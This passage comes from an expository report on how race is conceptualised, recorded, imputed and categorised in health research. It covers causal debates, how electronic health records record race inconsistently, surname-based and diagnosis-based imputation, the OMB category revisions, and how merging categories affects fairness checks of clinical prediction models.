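Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the terms of this debate. The article is about US discrimination law, but its argument applies to health research too. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a White man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the signs of race can be changed, but objects that they are only part of what race is. On a constructivist view, slavery, segregation and exclusion from jobs created racial categories and gave them their content. Race then affects what a person's other characteristics mean, so no two people can be identical in everything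 except race. On this view, treating race as separable from those characteristics reduces it to skin colour or a name.

This objection applies to the estimate of 4, because comparing patients "with the same insurance" assumes that insurance is separate from membership of group A. If exclusion from jobs with health insurance is part of being in group A, then adjusting for insurance removes part of the effect of race from the estimate.

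Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a category can be socially created and still be distinct from the signals that reveal it. Weinberger compares race to a painting's authenticity. It is a social fact that buyers care about authenticity, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could test the effect of authenticity by listing an original as a forgery and seeing how much less people offer. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé experiment works the same way. They randomly assigned stereotypically Black or White names and found that the names affected callbacks. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which survey respondents did not perceive that way. Weinberger thinks this choice makes sense only if a name is a signal of race, and counts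 it against Sen and Wasow's description of the name as a part of race.

Kohler-Hausmann and Weinberger disagree less than they seem to. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but says they do so because most people believe that equal credentials deserve equal treatment. Weinberger accepts that no experiment can settle what race is or why discriminating by it is wrong. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to satisfy both sides by modelling race as a higher-level summary of many lower-level features, so that a researcher has to state which features make it up. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* goes further and argues that, on many constructionist views, it is coherent to ask what would have happened to someone if they had been of a different race.

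Weinberger's answer seems sufficient for a narrow question, such as whether triage nurses treat Black and White patients differently. But readers may take the result to show more than it does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination, so these studies can establish or discredit a claim in court. If Halden Street gave its nurses matched cases and found no difference in treatment, it would have learned nothing about why group A lacks insurance.

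The 4-point gap at Halden Street comes from records, not from an experiment that varied a name or a photograph. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) offers a way to interpret the race coefficient in such data without imagining a change in a person's race. Under certain conditions, the coefficient is the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same socioeconomic circumstances. Here the imagined change is in insurance coverage, which a government could bring about. If group A's uninsured share fell from 55% to 25%, its risk would fall from 20% to 14%, leaving a gap of 4 points.

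This calculation assumes that lack of insurance causes all of the extra 20 points. If it causes only 10, and the rest arises because illness causes people to lose their coverage, equalising insurance would lower group A's risk by 3 points and leave a gap of 7. The regression and its predictions for Halden Street's current patients would be the same in both cases.

### The objection to race as a proxy for racism

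Some researchers who share Lett and colleagues' aims think their proxy claim misdescribes racism. In *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research*, Bell, Blackson and colleagues (2025) quote the claim and argue that, in a causal analysis, it makes racism the treatment, Black patients the treated group and White patients the untreated controls. Bell and colleagues object that White Americans also live within the system of racism, which gives them unfair advantages. When housing programmes excluded Black families, for example, White families gained wealth they would not otherwise have had. Researchers cannot use another racial group as the control either, because no group in the United States is outside the system.

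Suppose the observed risk is 20% for Black people and 10% for White people. If both groups would have a risk of 13% in a world without racism, then racism adds 7 points to Black people's risk and takes 3 off White people's. If both would have a risk of 10%, racism adds 10 points to Black people's risk and doesn't change White people's. A race variable can measure the difference between the groups, but it can't show what either group's risk would be without racism. Bell and colleagues cite the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger for the view that a world without racism is the right comparison. This is different from asking what would happen if Black people were White.

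They still see a use for comparing Black and White Americans, since the comparison shows that inequity exists. But to study how racism works, they prefer methods that let the effect of a condition differ by race. In the example, being uninsured adds 20 points in both groups. If it added 24 in group A, the racial gap would be 4 points among insured patients and 8 among uninsured ones, and no single coefficient on race could describe both. According to Nuru-Jeter and colleagues, the same income or education does not lead to the same health in every group, which is a reason to expect such differences.

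Bell and colleagues also recommend comparisons within one racial group, such as between Black immigrants and US-born Black people, or between Black people with darker and lighter skin. People with darker skin generally have worse health, although some evidence suggests that those with a medium tone are at the lowest risk. These designs avoid the problem of the White control group but have others. The preterm birth study, for instance, could not separate exposure to American racism from the better health of migrants. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a within-group study has nothing to compare if everyone in the group has similar exposure.

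Lett and colleagues could answer that the words Bell and colleagues quote already allow for White advantage. The full phrase is "social stratification achieved through systemic racism", and a stratified society has a top as well as a bottom. On that reading, race is a proxy for social position, and positions can be compared without an untreated group, just as a trial can compare a high dose of a drug with a low one. They could also point to their preference for direct measures of racism. This is a good defence of the phrase but a weaker one of "exposure to systemic racism", which they use in their abstract and conclusion, because "exposure" suggests that some people have none. They would also have to give up any claim that the gap between groups equals the harm that racism does.

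None of this would persuade the sceptic. Bell and colleagues suggest that researchers accept racism as the cause and focus on how it operates. That may be a sensible way to find things to change, but it assumes the answer to the sceptic's question about the 4.

### The dispute over race and genetic ancestry

Some geneticists and doctors reject essentialism and accept that race is a social category, but still think it carries useful information about ancestry, and so about disease. Burchard, Ziv and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *The Importance of Race and Ethnic Background in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice* (2003). They argued that some disease-linked variants are more common in some racial and ethnic groups than in others, and that ignoring these groups in research would harm the minority patients whom critics of using race wanted to protect. Oni-Orisan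 and colleagues made a similar argument in *Embracing Genetic Diversity to Improve Black Health* (2021).

*Implications of self-identified race, ethnicity, and genetic ancestry on genetic association studies* (Johnson and Pasaniuc, 2024) explains that populations around the world share most common genetic variants, and that these shared variants account for most of the inherited risk of common diseases. This is no longer in serious dispute. The variants also tend to have similar effects everywhere. One large international analysis found that effects differed significantly by ancestry in only 3% of the genome regions it linked to disease. Another, of about 50,000 people of non-European descent, found such differences in 23% of the regions whose links to disease it could replicate. The similarity varies by disease. Between people of European and East Asian ancestry, the correlation of genetic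 effects was 0.98 for schizophrenia but 0.46 for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers still disagree about how much of this variation is real.

Populations differ in how common particular genetic variants are. Those that left Africa lost much of their genetic diversity, and some variants that researchers have linked to disease in Ghana, Nigeria, Uganda and other African countries are extremely rare elsewhere. As Burchard and colleagues correctly argued, self-identified race carries some information about these frequencies because it correlates with ancestry. But a variant's frequency in a group is a weak guide to whether any one patient carries it. The National Academies note that the federal government does not consider its own racial categories scientific, although researchers sometimes use them as if they were.

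If the gene variant in the earlier table accounted for the entire race coefficient of 4, the regression would predict a 9% risk for every insured patient in group A. The true risk would be 3% for the 85% who don't carry the variant and 43% for the 15% who do. The prediction would match the group's average risk but no individual patient's. Adding the results of a genetic test for the variant to the model would reduce the race coefficient to zero.

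The main reply to the 2003 argument is that if ancestry or a gene is what matters, researchers should measure it directly. In *Race and Genetic Ancestry in Medicine* (2021), Borrell, Elhawary and colleagues, including Burchard and Ziv, pressed for measuring genetic ancestry. They did not want medicine to ignore race, partly because it also reflects social conditions. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization*, a study of dementia, shows how researchers can account for a specific gene. Black participants of African ancestry were more likely to carry APOE-ε4, a gene variant associated with dementia and with the marker of inflammation under study, so the researchers ran further models to check whether the variant had distorted their results.

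The remaining dispute is about usefulness. Few hospitals have a genome for every patient, and for many diseases nobody knows all the variants that matter. Defenders of using race can argue that a rough average is better than nothing when there is no test, but this has to be checked for each model and each disease. Genetic scores, which add up many variants to predict disease, also have gaps. Researchers have usually developed them in Europeans, and those scores work poorly in people of mostly non-European ancestry. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* describes a field that is moving away from racial labels. It reports that these labels have hindered minority patients' access to care, but that leaving race out can hide disparities.

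Replacing race with overall ancestry would not settle the argument about the 4 either, because Americans with more African ancestry also tend to have darker skin and so may face more discrimination. If a model included percentage of African ancestry and its coefficient were positive, the essentialist, Lett and colleagues and the sceptic could each interpret it as they did the 4. They would have much less room to disagree about a single genetic variant whose biological function is known.

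## How race is recorded, misrecorded and filled in

In the examples so far, Halden Street knows which group each patient belongs to. Real records have gaps and contradictions, many of which arise at the registration desk.

### At the registration desk

Best practice is for patients to report their own race, or for parents to report a child's. They may tell a clerk, use a kiosk or log in to an online portal. *Evaluating Demographic Data to Improve Confidence in Equity Analytics* describes a children's hospital system in Ohio that uses all three and trains its clerks in how to ask. But Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) report in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* that registration staff at their own institution, in Kansas City, sometimes assumed a patient's race or ethnicity instead of asking, to avoid an uncomfortable question.

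Massachusetts requires hospitals to collect race, ethnicity and language. In *Responses of Massachusetts hospitals to a state mandate*, executives from 17 hospitals recalled staff worrying that patients would be reluctant to answer. One executive remembered patients' reaction to the questions as "I'm not an American so you don't want to treat me?" Some patients declined to answer, and others called themselves "American" whatever their background.

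The categories offered also vary between hospitals. Most US health records follow a 1997 federal standard with five racial categories and a separate question about Hispanic or Latino origin. HL7, the body whose standard hospitals most often use to exchange records, sorts almost 900 finer categories under those five. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) notes that hospitals can adapt the list to their own purposes. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, found 6 racial options at one Michigan children's system, 17 at another and 49 at a third. The list of 49 offered "Black", "African American" and "Black or African American" as separate choices. At Cowden and colleagues' hospital, the "Ethnicity" field covered only Hispanic origin, while other ethnic backgrounds went under "Nationality",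 an optional field that clerks did not always ask about.

### Reducing several answers to one value

A patient may select two races, or give different answers on different visits. Most analyses need a single value per patient, which requires a rule for reducing multiple answers to one.

Suppose a parent ticks both "White" and "Black" for a child. For part of their analysis, Freed and colleagues gave priority to minority groups, with Black first, so they would count this child as Black, while Cowden and colleagues would count the child as multiracial. If the hospital's software accepts only one answer, the child could be recorded as White. When a patient's answers change over time, *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) keeps the earliest one, while other researchers keep the latest. *Completeness, agreement, and representativeness of ethnicity recording*, which covers British records, uses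 a ranked set of rules to pick one ethnicity per patient and warns that a different ranking might change the size of the groups.

Institutions also need rules for recording missing data on race. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*, examined a national COVID-19 database that pools the records of 6.5 million patients from 56 institutions. Race was missing for 11.3% of patients. Thirty-one institutions marked missing race in 29 different ways, most often with a zero. Another 1.6% of patients had refused to answer, and 5.5% were recorded as "Other".

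Of the patients recorded as "Other", 61% were Hispanic, partly because the rules of one widely used data format put patients in that category if their race field contains "Hispanic". The category also included every American Indian and Alaska Native patient, because the National Institutes of Health had chosen to obscure their data until it could consult the tribes. Another 18,885 patients with the code "Black" had not been assigned to the standard category "Black or African American", so a researcher who searched for that category would miss them.

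Race can be missing from a record because the patient declined to answer, nobody asked, or a code failed to convert. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* uses a list of keywords to find all records without a reported race, whether the patient declined or the answer is unknown. That is reasonable for counting missing values, but a prediction model can learn from the reason a value is missing. Suppose clerks at Halden Street fill in missing race for patients on the wards, who are there for days, but not for patients who went home. In the training table, "unknown" would then strongly predict discharge. At triage, however, every new patient starts as "unknown", so the model would give patients who are about to be admitted scores that are too low.

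### Six measures of race

Two entries for the same person's race can differ even if nobody made a mistake. In *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016), the sociologist Wendy Roth separates six things that people call "race". The table lists them with the usual ways of measuring each, taken from *Color disparities in cognitive aging among Puerto Ricans on the archipelago*. It illustrates them with an invented patient, a man born in Puerto Rico.

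| Measure | How researchers obtain it | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question | "Puerto Rican" |
| Self-classification | A list of boxes | Ticks "White", because the list of races has no Hispanic option |
| Observed race | An interviewer's or clerk's judgement | "Black" |
| Reflected race | Asking what race people believe others take them to be | "Hispanic" |
| Phenotype | A rating of skin tone or other features | Medium-brown skin |
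| Racial ancestry | Family history or a genetic test | African, European and Indigenous |

A man who identifies as White but looks Black to others will be recorded as White at a hospital where he fills in the form himself, and as Black at one where a clerk goes by his looks. Both entries are accurate, since the first records how he identifies and the second how he is perceived. A "sex" column can be ambiguous in the same way, since it may hold either sex at birth or gender. Most of the epidemiology studies that Martinez and colleagues reviewed did not make clear which of Roth's measures of race they had used.

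The choice of measure matters more for some groups than for others, as in the 1970 census comparison. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites an analysis of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System in which self-identified race matched the race others saw for 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The review calls the second measure observer-identified, but it is probably reflected race in Roth's terms, because respondents themselves report how others see them.

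Even self-classification depends on who answers and when. Cowden and colleagues asked 96 teenagers and their caregivers separately for the teenager's race and ethnicity, and 18 pairs gave different answers. Often the answers differed only in detail, as when a teenager said "Mexican" and the caregiver added "Hispanic". People also change their answers over the years. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), which brought Roth's scheme to research on fair algorithms, points out that appearance and other people's reactions can influence how people identify without fully determining it.

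### How often records disagree

Discordance is disagreement between two records of the same person's race or ethnicity. The largest comparison is *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), which used records from 1,290 US primary-care practices. The Census Bureau matched the patients to their census and survey answers by name, date of birth, address and similar details, but not by race. This gave 5.86 million patients whose race the Census Bureau knew. The practices had recorded no race for 19.3% of them. Among the 4.7 million patients with a race in both sources, the two disagreed for 8.0%.

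Practices had no race recorded for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. A researcher with only the practices' data could count the missing entries but not tell which racial groups those patients belonged to.

Among patients whose two entries differed, the practices recorded 66.7% as White, while the census data recorded only 15.3% as White and most of the rest as Hispanic or multiracial. Some of this difference comes from the forms. About 125,000 patients had several races in the census data and one in the medical record, and 86% of them went to practices that had over 1,000 patients each but no multiracial patients on file. Practices that large are very unlikely to have had none, so their systems probably accepted only one answer.

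Discordance between the medical record and the census data falls from 8.0% to 5.4% if a single race in the record counts as a match when it is one of several in the census. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar rate, 5.1%, between two of the Census Bureau's own sources. They suggest that roughly 3 percentage points of the discordance may be procedural and 5 may reflect people's changing or flexible identities. They acknowledge that this is only one possible reading, because the two figures of about 5% might have different causes. For example, one member of a household answers the census for everyone, which could produce differences without anyone's identity changing. Ouyang and colleagues do not treat the census entry as the correct one.

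The choice of source for race data affected the rates of all 50 health outcomes examined. Among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the rate of type 2 diabetes was 13.7% using the practices' entries and 17.0%, or 24% higher, using the census entries. The gap between them and White patients was 1.4 percentage points using the practices' entries, which could be due to chance, and 5.5 points using the census entries.

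This change had two causes. First, by the study's counts, only about 2,300 of the 12,700 patients whom practices had listed as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander were in that group in the census data, and the others had a lower diabetes rate. Some of these mismatches may come from an older federal category that combined Asians with Pacific Islanders. Second, White patients with no race in their medical record had a diabetes rate of 7.1%, so the White rate fell once the census data added them. Their rate was probably low because people who rarely see a doctor give the practice fewer chances to record their race or diagnose diabetes.

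Other studies used people's own reports as the standard. In *Comparing EHR-recorded Race/Ethnicity to Self-reported Race/Ethnicity*, Sulieman compared health records with survey answers for 217,546 participants in *All of Us* and found that race differed for 12%. Agreement was highest for White participants, followed by Black and Asian participants, and much lower for Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and mixed-race participants. Ethnicity, which has fewer options, differed for only 4%.

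Freed and colleagues surveyed the parents of 4,333 children at the three Michigan systems, giving each family the same list of options that its hospital used. The parent's answer exactly matched the record for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. A child whose parent ticked "White" and "Black" counted as a mismatch unless the record had both, which helps explain why these figures look much worse than the 12% mismatch in *All of Us*. After the researchers merged the answers into five or six broad groups, 79% to 88% matched.

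The study concludes that more categories create more room for error. That is true of exact matches, but the figures don't show it for the merged groups, where the system with 17 options matched best, at 88%, followed by the one with 49 options at 82% and the one with 6 at 79%. How clerks ask may matter more than the number of options.

Health records often fail to show that a patient is multiracial. In Cowden and colleagues' survey of 561 families, 26.8% of the children had two or more racial or ethnic identities, compared with 11.6% in the hospital's records. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found race wrong in 13% of the records at another medical centre. The centre's software let clerks select several races, but some clerks may not have known that.

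A hospital can also compare a patient's records from different visits. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: ED Race/Ethnicity Data Quality Needs Improvement* (2024) reports on a study of more than half a million people who made at least two emergency visits at 42 Michigan hospitals between late 2018 and late 2021. Recorded race or ethnicity changed between visits for 1.7% of adults and 7% of children. The low figure for adults is weak evidence of accuracy, because if a clerk enters the wrong race at the first visit and nobody asks again, the same error will appear at every later visit.

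### What misrecorded race does to a fairness check

Suppose group A has 1,000 people, of whom 20% have a disease, and group B has 9,000, of whom 10% have it. A hospital records 20% of group A as B and 2% of group B as A, with the same error rates for sick and healthy people.

| | People | With the disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| True B | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Recorded as A | 800 from A + 180 from B = 980 | 160 + 18 = 178 | 18.2% |
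| Recorded as B | 8,820 from B + 200 from A = 9,020 | 882 + 40 = 922 | 10.2% |

A true gap of 10 percentage points appears as a gap of 8. The hospital would not notice the error from the totals, because it expects about 1,000 people in group A and finds 980, but 18% of those 980 belong to group B. Group A's rate changes much more than group B's because group B is so much larger that even a small share of it is many people compared with group A.

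The error rates in this example are realistic. In Michigan, at least 97% of children recorded as Black were also Black according to their parents, but only 71% to 91% of children whose parents called them Black were recorded as Black. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites an earlier study in which health records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black.

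A fairness check uses the same recorded groups. Suppose a model misses half of the sick people in A and a third of those in B, a gap of 17 percentage points in the false-negative rate. Among sick people recorded as A, it misses 86 of 178 (80 from A and 6 from B), or 48%. Among those recorded as B, it misses 314 of 922 (294 from B and 20 from A), or 34%. The measured gap is therefore 14 points, and a hospital that investigates only gaps above 15 points would not investigate it.

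When the mistakes are unrelated to illness, as here, they make the groups look more alike. Mistakes that are related to illness can make the groups look more different. If the 200 people from A whom the hospital recorded as B were all healthy, the recorded rates would be 22.2% and 9.8%, a gap of more than 12 points. The patients whose race a clerk guesses may well be healthy people who come in only once. So a hospital can't assume that the true gap is larger than the one it measures. It could ask random samples of sick and healthy patients for their race again, and use the answers to estimate the error in the recorded rates.

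Leaving out everyone whose race is missing has similar effects. In the primary-care data, this would remove 39% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients from the check but only 18% of White patients. The patients removed were less likely to have diabetes than those who stayed.

### Estimating race from surname and address

Instead of dropping patients with no recorded race, researchers can fill in an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. One common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has the patient's surname, then adjusts it according to where the patient lives:

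P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

Here P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race, and P(place | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the patient's neighbourhood.

For example, a patient might have a surname shared by people who are 60% White and 40% Black, and live in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 6 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black, omitting the shared denominator of 10,000. The estimated probability that the patient is Black is 2.4 ÷ (0.6 + 2.4), or 80%.

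Multiplying the two terms assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails if, for example, Black immigrants from one country share a set of surnames and settle in the same few districts. The method also assumes that the hospital's patients resemble the general population with the same names and addresses. Its categories come from the census tables, which can be out of date. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the widely used 2010 surname tables still combine Asians and Pacific Islanders, so most estimates cannot separate two groups whose diabetes rates may differ greatly.

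Using these probabilities to compare groups can also hide differences between them. Suppose 100 patients each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 80 of them are Black. If 20% of the Black patients and 10% of the White patients have a disease, 18 of the 100 have it. A researcher who doesn't know which patients are Black can only count each one as 80% Black and 20% White, so the estimated rate is 18% for both groups. With many surnames and neighbourhoods, the method can detect differences between mostly Black and mostly White areas, but neither it nor a fairness check based on its estimates can detect differences between Black and White people who share a surname and a neighbourhood.

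BISG may be more useful for finding faulty records. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that practices compare their entries with its estimates. If a practice records no Hispanic patients but has many whose names and addresses make Hispanic origin likely, its form or software is probably at fault.

### Estimating race from disease history

BISG needs names and addresses, which anonymised datasets leave out. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network to infer race from age, gender and about 15,000 codes for diagnoses and other medical events. Their data were 1.65 million patient histories from New York and Chicago. The network gives each patient four probabilities that add up to one, for White, Black, Hispanic and Other, so it cannot represent someone who is both Black and Hispanic.

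The network's most likely answer was right for 66.8% of patients, compared with 64.4% for the best of several simpler methods. But always answering "Other" would have been right for 53.2%, the share of patients in that class. The codes that influenced the network included high blood pressure and HIV counselling, which counted more towards Hispanic and Black than towards White. Sickle cell anaemia pointed towards Black and Hispanic, and Lyme disease towards White.

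Researchers usually want to know a patient's race in order to study disease, which is a problem when race has been inferred from disease. Suppose 1,000 patients have no recorded race. Half are Black and half are White, and 24% of the Black patients and 16% of the White patients have a certain disease. Of the 200 patients with the disease, 60% are Black, and of the 800 without it, slightly more than half are White. A program that uses only this disease to pick the likelier race will label all 200 sick patients Black and all 800 healthy ones White, so in the completed data every Black patient has the disease and no White patient does. RIDDLE uses thousands of codes, so no single disease would have such an extreme effect, but choosing the likeliest race still exaggerates the links between diseases and races.

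Assigning race at random according to the probabilities avoids the exaggeration. Of the sick patients, 60% would be recorded as Black, and the completed data would again show rates of about 24% and 16%. But the same gap would appear if the disease were equally common among the Black and White patients whose race is missing. The program learned from other patients that the disease is more common in Black people and assigns race accordingly, so a racial gap found among these patients only reflects the program's own rule. If doctors had diagnosed the disease more readily in Black patients because they expected to find it there, the program would learn that pattern too.

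This approach works if patients with missing race resemble those with recorded race, after accounting for their other data. Kim and colleagues tested a simpler case, where race was missing completely at random, and left other patterns of missing data for later work. In real records, race is not missing completely at random. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,309 children with staphylococcal infections in Atlanta. Race was missing for 3.7% and ethnicity for 30.3%, and both gaps were more common among children with public insurance and those in poorer neighbourhoods.

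Li and colleagues also tried four ways of filling in missing race and ethnicity, using each child's age, gender, insurance and neighbourhood data. The best method got ethnicity right for 91.2% of the children in a test set, but labelling every child non-Hispanic would have been right about 90% of the time, since the reported figures imply that only about 10% were Hispanic. None of the four methods identified more than a third of the Hispanic children, or more than a tenth of those in the "Other" race category.

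Estimated race can be used in studies of racial differences, where it is most likely to distort the results. *Inferring Personalized and Race-Specific Causal Effects of Genomic Aberrations on Gleason Scores* looks for genetic changes whose effects on the grade of prostate cancer differ by race. Race was unknown for the 179 patients in its validation data, so the researchers trained a network similar to RIDDLE on their main dataset and used it to label 144 of them European American, 22 African American and 13 Asian. If the network's 112 inputs overlap with the genetic changes or tumour grades under study, the validation is partly circular, because the patients' races were estimated from the patterns that the study set out to confirm. Halden Street would have the same problem if it estimated race from earlier diagnoses and then used the estimates to check its admission model, which also uses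 those diagnoses. A difference in error rates between the estimated groups might then reflect the patients' illnesses and have little to do with their race.

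## How categories are merged and split

An accurate record can still put very different patients in one category. Halden Street's list of races, like most lists in US hospitals, comes from the federal government, which created it largely to enforce civil rights law. Developers change what a fairness check can detect when they merge categories that have too few patients, or split categories by gender to find errors that don't show up in the broader group.

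### Where the US categories come from

The list dates from 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees government statistics, issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the original racial categories were American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. A separate item recorded whether a person was of Hispanic origin. Agencies had to assign a person of mixed descent to the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", which is closer to observed race than to identity.

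In 1997, OMB revised the directive to make self-identification the preferred method, let people report more than one race, and separate Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians. The revision produced the five races and the separate Hispanic question that most health records still use.

The five race categories did not fit many Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either reported no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024). When the Census Bureau tested a single combined question in 1.2 million homes in 2015, far fewer Hispanic respondents chose "Some Other Race". OMB therefore replaced the separate race and ethnicity questions with one in 2024. Respondents can select as many categories as they like,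 and "Hispanic or Latino" alone counts as a complete answer.

Some Afro-Latino commenters feared that people who are both Black and Latino would select only "Hispanic or Latino" and be left out of counts of Black Americans. The evidence is mixed. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos between the two formats. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants selected only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had selected both that and "Black or African American" when they signed up. OMB adopted the combined question anyway and called for more research.

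The 2024 revision also created a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom the 1997 standard classified as White. Nearly all public comments on the category were favourable, but it is less clear whom it should include. Some commenters wanted Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people included, but in the 2015 test most people who identified with those groups did not choose the category when it was offered. OMB calls its categories "sociopolitical constructs" and says it is not trying to define race biologically or genetically.

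In late 2026 the revision is in force, but few agencies have to follow it yet. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the new standard still applied but postponed the deadlines. Agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to change their forms, and the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. The administration is also reconsidering the revision, according to an official's comments reported by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new question in the American Community Survey, its largest survey, and said it would keep the 1997 standard, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Supporters of the revision think this discards a decade of research. The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank,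 objects that the revision gives the state a more elaborate way to sort citizens by race.

The Census Bureau (2026) went further in September and proposed not asking about race in the 2030 census, arguing that a count for dividing seats in Congress should be "colorblind". Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Bureau also argues that more people might answer a shorter form and that government records can supply some of the information. Civil rights advocates reply that the government would then decide people's race for them and get it wrong more often. The public comment period closed on 2 November, and the proposal is not yet final.

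If the US census stopped asking about race, hospitals would be affected indirectly, because methods that estimate a patient's race from surname and address depend on census tables that break down both by race. The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but it is a sample, so its figures for small neighbourhoods and small groups are less precise than a full count.

The 2024 format affects models more directly. If Halden Street adopts it in 2027, a patient from a Lebanese family whom the hospital recorded as White in 2024 may be recorded as Middle Eastern or North African, and a patient previously recorded as White and Hispanic may be recorded as only Hispanic. A model trained on the old records would receive the same codes, but they would no longer cover the same people. The hospital could convert new answers to the old categories only roughly, because nobody can tell which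 race a patient who ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" would have chosen on the old form.

### What merging hides

Lett and colleagues' 2022 framework uses "Hispanic/Latine" as its main example of an overly broad category, because it covers people of any race and many national histories. *Intersectional and marginal debiasing in prediction models for emergency admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) allows a small test of this claim. Using records from Boston Children's Hospital, it lists how often emergency visits ended in admission for each combination of race and ethnicity.

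| Children recorded as Hispanic | Visits | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 527 | 98 | 19% |
| Black | 463 | 47 | 10% |
| "Other" race | 5,775 | 569 | 10% |
| All, including smaller groups | 6,799 | 717 | 11% |

A model given only "Hispanic" would start from a rate of 11%, which is close for most of these children but much too low for those also recorded as White, whose rate was 19%. A model given only "White" would overestimate the rate for this group, since the rate for White children who were not Hispanic was 24%.

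The table also illustrates the problem that led OMB to change its question. The race is "Other" for 85% of visits by Hispanic children. Some of these families had probably entered "Hispanic or Latino" as a race, an option on the hospital's list that the researchers moved to the ethnicity field.

"Other" is an even odder group than "Hispanic", because its members share only that no listed category applied to them. At Boston Children's it also included everyone whose race was unknown and everyone who declined or was unable to answer. The group accounts for 8,507 visits, more than any named race, and 12% of them ended in admission. The admission rate was 10% for Hispanic children in the group and 16% for the rest. Neither figure would help a doctor interpret a prediction for a particular child in the group, who might belong to a small Indigenous people or have a parent who skipped the question.

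Merging distorts a fairness check in a similar way. Suppose Halden Street's "Asian" category contains 90 admitted patients of Chinese descent, of whom the model misses 9, and 10 of Hmong descent, of whom it misses 4. The false-negative rates are 10% and 40%, but the rate for the merged category is 13%, which hides how often the model misses Hmong patients. The more one group outnumbers the other, the closer the merged rate is to the larger group's rate.

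*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) compared how well five risk scores worked across 26 detailed groups, using 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital that records detailed backgrounds as well as broad ones. Performance differed significantly within the broad racial categories, and often more than it did between them, so a check on the usual four or five categories would have missed much of the variation. The differences had more than one source, since the groups differed both in how common the outcomes were and in how the inputs related to them. All the scores predate the current generation of models, but a newer model trained on the same broad categories has no obvious protection against the problem, and developers can only find out whether it is affected by checking detailed groups.

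Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. The papers' categories often followed those in US law, but the customs of academic computer science influenced them as much. Some papers used more than one notion of race within a single analysis. Few described how they chose their categories and fewer justified them, although fairness research depends on comparing groups. Martinez and colleagues found the same gap in epidemiology.

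Chance alone can move a small group's false-negative rate a long way. Merging small groups gives a steadier estimate, but the combined group may not be as meaningful as the separate ones. The 2022 framework's advice to merge groups for the main analysis but also report each one separately seems a fair compromise, provided the separate figures include margins of error.

### Splitting by race and gender together

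Checking a model's errors by race and then by gender can miss an error that affects, say, Black women but not Black people or women as a whole.

| Admitted, of those scored 50% | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

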